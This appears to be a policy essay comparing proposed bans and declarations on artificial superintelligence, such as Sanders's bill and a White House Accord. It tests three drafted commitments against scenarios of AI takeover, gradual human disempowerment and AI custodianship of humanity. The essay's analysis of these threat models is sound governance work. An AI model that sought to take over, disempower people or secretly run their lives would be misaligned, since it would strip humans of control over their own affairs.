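Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would apply only in the United States, so it would require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, calls the ban permanent and reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. A later Congress could repeal the ban, though, which makes it a weaker safeguard but lets later generations recover anything it takes from them.

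| Text | Legal force | Whose control does it address? | A future it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement on extinction | None | Nobody's | Zookeeper |
| Statement on Superintelligence | None | Unspecified people who control a superintelligence | A dictator with obedient AI, once the conditions are met |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | None | Operators, institutions and humanity | A poor but self-governing humanity |
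| Nobel laureates' declaration | None | Mainly operators and nuclear commanders | Gradual disempowerment |
| White House Accord | None, though Trump called it morally binding | The companies' own | World rule by one company |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Binding if passed | Government control over what companies build | 1984, run with weaker AI |

### One vague sentence, rewritten three ways

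The sentence "AI must not displace humanity" could appear in almost any of these texts, but a drafter who wanted it to rule out particular futures would have to decide what it protects. Each version below is a strict promise with no end date.

A Survival version could read:

> Nobody may build or use AI in a way that kills people on a mass scale or reduces the number of living, biological human beings below one billion.

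This excludes Conquerors, Descendants, the pandemic that begins Reversion, the reserve of 10,000 people, and the war with obedient AI that the Pro-Human AI Declaration largely permits. It leaves open the Benevolent Dictator, a voluntary handover, and even Tegmark's happiness factory, whose designers told the AI to keep at least a billion humans. The minimum is arbitrary, but a few surviving villages would satisfy a commitment without one.

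A Control version could read:

> Most human adults must always be able to change the course of civilisation, through institutions that answer to them, and to take back any power given to AI and manage without it.

This version excludes every kind of custodial survival, a dictator with obedient AI, and permanent handover, however many people vote for it. The words "manage without it" exclude gradual disempowerment, and governments can test each year whether that condition is met. The version also excludes equal citizenship with eighty billion digital minds, because humans would then have only 9% of the votes. To permit that, the wording would have to say "human affairs" instead of "civilisation". The version still allows a self-governing humanity that is poor, ill or at war.

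A Flourishing version could read:

> There must always be human beings, and nearly all of them must have the health, security, company and personal freedom to live lives that they would judge good if they knew the facts.

The first few words rule out a world without people, which would satisfy the rest. This version also excludes the Zookeeper, 1984 and Reversion, even if people freely voted for Reversion. The condition "if they knew the facts" excludes the Protector God too, if its subjects would think less of their lives after learning who had been running them. The version permits the Benevolent Dictator as long as its subjects, fully informed, would call their lives good. It also permits a humanity that has dwindled peacefully to 10,000 contented villagers, because it requires only that some human beings exist.
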